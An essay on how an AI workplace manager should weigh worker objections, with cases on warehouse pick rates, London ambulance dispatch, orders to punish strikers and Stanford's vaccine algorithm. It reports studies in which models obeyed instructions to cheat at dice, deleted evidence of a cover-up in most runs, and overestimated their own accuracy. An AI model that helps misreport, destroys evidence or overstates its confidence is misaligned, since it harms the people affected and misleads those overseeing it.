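The sum counts a dollar lost by the deployer the same as a dollar's worth of injury to a picker, although only the deployer chose the target. It also wrongly treats legal rights as negotiable. If a target of 120 leaves no time for legally guaranteed breaks, the deployer has to change it even if that costs $60,000 a week.

A pause also sets a precedent, because managers and workers will expect the same response to similar evidence next time. The same software may also run many sites. A pause in 1,000 such warehouses would cost $6 million a week, so the AI manager would need some reason to think the pace was dangerous at the other warehouses too.

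Incentives also matter, because pickers who want a slower week have a reason to sign whether or not they believe the pace causes injuries. Suppose reviewers have examined the pace thoroughly and put the probability of danger at 0.02, and 36 pickers then sign another petition. If people sign almost as readily when the pace is safe, as in the earlier example of strategic signing, the probability rises only to about 0.03 and the target should stay. If the signatures reflect 36 independent judgments based on new experience, the probability rises to about 0.73 and the AI manager should pause again. A group therefore has no permanent veto, provided the AI manager keeps a record of earlier checks and can retrieve it.

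### Whether a language model can apply the threshold

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form. An agent should act on its own only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If we replace asking with pausing, the warehouse figures give a threshold of 1 − 0.15, so the AI manager should keep the target at 120 only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that the pace is safe.

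The researchers tested eight models on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half of its predictions. This was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano, although OpenAI makes both. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

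Instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65 per cent of the time at first, and 87 per cent once it was told that an error was four times as bad as asking and was given more time to reason. A small model trained to write out the calculation was right close to 100 per cent of the time when the prompt included the likely accuracy of its predictions, and about 84 per cent of the time without that information.

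An AI manager will not know the true probability that a pace is unsafe, so it must estimate it. The deployer can at least set the threshold in the scheduling software's settings, instead of relying on the model's own caution, and test the model's estimates against past disputes.

### Ambulance crews who object mid-shift

On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service began to rely entirely on software to choose which ambulance to send. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that the software needed nearly perfect information about where each vehicle was and what it was doing. For months, control staff had kept paper records and overridden the software's bad choices, but the service dropped both safeguards that day. The average wait for someone to answer a call peaked at about ten minutes, though no coroner's court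 had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death.

Crews and control staff had no confidence in the system by then. Managers constantly blamed its problems on deliberate misuse by crews. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this and thought any misuse would have been only one of many causes. Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* reports that Page, who led the inquiry, criticised managers for not listening to what staff had observed. The software crashed on 4 November and the service went back to its manual system, according to the University of St Andrews' *The London Ambulance Computer-Aided Despatch System*.

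Going back can also delay care for patients. When a later system failed just after midnight on New Year's Day 2017, call handlers used paper for about six hours, and the failure contributed to delays, according to London Ambulance Service's *New Years Day CAD outage report 27 June 2017* (2017). A planned switch would probably do less damage, because this one was unplanned and happened on the busiest night of the year.

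An AI dispatcher whose crews object in the middle of a shift should therefore keep sending ambulances and alert the control-room supervisor within minutes. If a crew reports that the screen shows it in the wrong place, the dispatcher should correct the location at once, because the crew knows where it is. Supervisors should be able to override individual assignments, as staff could before 26 October. London crews also resented working further and further from their home stations. That complaint deserves an answer, but it can wait until the end of the shift because it isn't keeping anyone waiting for an ambulance.

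Returning fully to manual dispatch makes sense if trained staff are ready and the software's errors are delaying more patients than switching would. How often the crews' corrections turn out to be right matters more to this decision than how many crews object.

### A group that wants worse shifts for a colleague

Suppose 36 pickers sign a petition asking the AI manager to put an unpopular colleague on permanent night shifts. The AI manager should leave the rota unchanged. The signatures are evidence that many people dislike the colleague, but not that the colleague deserves worse hours, and the change would harm only someone who did not sign.

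The demand may still contain a claim that someone should check. If the signers say that the colleague drives a forklift dangerously, night shifts would not make the driving safer, but a human should hear from both sides. Meanwhile, the AI manager could give the colleague other work at the same pay if it has permission.

American coal miners made a demand of this kind, based on a serious safety claim, in *Gateway Coal Co. v. United Mine Workers of America*. They refused to work with three foremen in a dispute over required safety procedures. A lawyer in the case told the U.S. Supreme Court that the company had reluctantly suspended all three, intending to reinstate them once the state clarified their certification. The suspension was tied to the alleged danger, and an outside authority would determine when it ended. The miners rejected binding arbitration, but the trial court ordered both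 sides to submit the dispute to an impartial umpire.

### An order to penalise strikers

An AI manager should refuse an order to give strikers the worst shifts and report the order to whoever handles the company's legal matters. It should not apply the cost calculation here, because punishing a lawful strike would be wrong even if it saved $40,000.

Human employees have a similar exception to "work now, grieve later". The UFT, New York's teachers' union, advises members in *Insubordination* that they need not obey a directive that would violate the law. This exception can be limited to clearly illegal orders. In FLRA's *VA Medical Center and AFGE Local 2386* (1990), an arbitrator upheld a reprimand because the order did not involve "flagrant and obvious illegality".

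It can be hard to tell whether a strike is lawful, especially for software, but the AI manager can usually delay any penalty until a human has taken legal advice. The deployer loses little by waiting, whereas a striker who loses next week's shifts may be unable to pay the rent.

Models have a mixed record of refusing dishonest instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people gave instructions to human and machine agents in a game where misreporting die rolls earned money. About half the human agents refused instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they were paid to comply. The machine agents, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, overwhelmingly obeyed.

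*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models in a far more dramatic scenario. A chief executive harms an employee who has found evidence of fraud, and tells an AI agent to delete the employee's messages, including a plea for help. The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs, ten per model. Four models never did, and one of those, GPT-5.2, tried to get help every time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to cover up a violent crime in all ten of Rivasseau's runs, but it was among the models that cheated at dice. A model that refuses to help with a serious wrong may therefore still carry out a small, routine one, and giving strikers bad shifts looks more like the dice game. Köbis and colleagues found that the most effective safeguard was a strongly worded ban on the specific act. A deployer that wants to punish strikers won't add such a ban, so the vendor or developer would have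 to. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### A deployer that never answers

Silence from a director is ambiguous for a day or two. But if the director has an even chance of answering on any given shift, the chance of ten shifts passing without a reply is about one in a thousand. After ten silent shifts, the AI manager should assume that nobody is reading its messages.

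The deployer should decide in advance what happens in that case. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how people and agents work together, lets an agent attach to a question a default answer that applies if no human replies within a set time. For the pickers, the automatic return to 100 described earlier could be the default whenever the probability of danger is above 0.15. At a probability of 0.27, each week without a reply adds $10,800 in expected injury costs, so waiting three weeks would cost more than pausing for five.

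An AI manager without permission to pause should contact a second person the deployer named in advance. If that person doesn't answer either, it should leave the target unchanged and tell the pickers that nobody has answered, so they can go to their union or an inspector.

### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals in California used an algorithm to choose which staff would get their first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, then reversed the decision within days. Only seven of more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors in training, were on the algorithm's list, according to Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). Many residents regularly treated COVID-19 patients, while some of the senior doctors ahead of them worked from home.

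The formula used rules that people had written by hand, and it scored each employee on factors such as age and how common the virus was in their job or department. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* reports that a chief resident told colleagues they had scored badly because they were young and had no assigned location to enter. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) quotes a Harvard expert who thought a simple trial with staff members' ages and jobs would have exposed the problem. The list also contradicted the hospital's own plan to begin with people who cared for patients in higher-acuity settings (Stanford Health Care, *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit*, 2020).

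The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on Thursday 17 December, and more than 200 residents and fellows protested the next morning. The hospital's chief executive, David Entwistle, told the protesters, "We'll correct it. We know that it's wrong" (The Hill's *Stanford doctors hold protest over university's vaccine rollout plan* (2020)). Stanford changed its approach that evening. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose, and departments were choosing who went first, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

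This was easy because anyone could check the complaint by counting names, more doses were due within days, and the protesters were doctors with national press attention. Couriers who dispute a pay formula usually have none of these advantages.

The residents had allies before the protest, but those allies could not withdraw the list. Officials admitted in an email that many leaders had argued for including trainees. The head of surgery, Mary Hawn, could only ask colleagues on the list to bring a resident to take their place. So before a decision takes effect, objections to it have to reach someone who can cancel it.

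That person also needs a deadline. The chief residents believed that leaders had learned of the error on Tuesday and chosen not to fix it. The chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, declined to say whether they had known. He told the Daily that people had mistaken draft lists for final ones, and that corrections began on Thursday morning. In their apology, the leaders accepted that they should have acted faster.

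Stanford's reversal was messy because it had no earlier allocation to return to, and pausing would have left vaccine in the freezer. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* quotes a resident who called Friday a "free-for-all", with people vaccinated in the order they queued until the doses ran out. A deployer that may have to suspend an algorithm should prepare a fallback before anyone objects.

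### Would the rule teach workers to protest and deployers to remove it?

If an AI manager sometimes pauses when people object, workers have a reason to object and deployers have a reason to switch off the pausing rule. This is the most serious problem with the approach because both reactions are sensible for the people involved.

Complaint procedures can fill up with weak cases. In *Distressed Grievance Procedures; Their Rehabilitation*, Ross complained that some unions and employers arbitrate "chronically and promiscuously", so that trivial disputes end in full hearings. The rule should limit this problem because it depends on the probability of harm, which a petition with no new evidence barely changes. Workers who learn that dated injury reports achieve more than signatures will collect those reports, and the deployer should want them to.

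But deployers may misjudge the rule even when it works. Suppose an AI manager pauses 20 times, always at a probability of 0.15, and the pauses cost $120,000 in total. On average, three of them prevent $40,000 of injuries each, so the rule breaks even, but the other 17 look like false alarms. The deployer sees the output lost in every pause but not the injuries prevented. It should raise the threshold only if, over many pauses, fewer than 15 per cent prove justified.

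A deployer that doesn't pay the full cost of injuries has a stronger motive to remove the rule. If it pays only $10,000 of the $40,000, and the pickers and public services pay the rest, its own threshold for pausing is 0.6. At a probability of 0.27, the deployer saves money by continuing, even though a pause would be better for everyone combined.

Better design can't fix that, because although a developer can train a model to report dangers honestly, the deployer decides which model to use and whether it may edit the target. The rule will last where the law, a union contract or the cost of injuries gives the deployer a reason to keep it. It is least secure on platforms whose couriers are self-employed and pay for their own injuries. If the threshold were in a published policy, the deployer would at least have to remove it openly, and the couriers would know.
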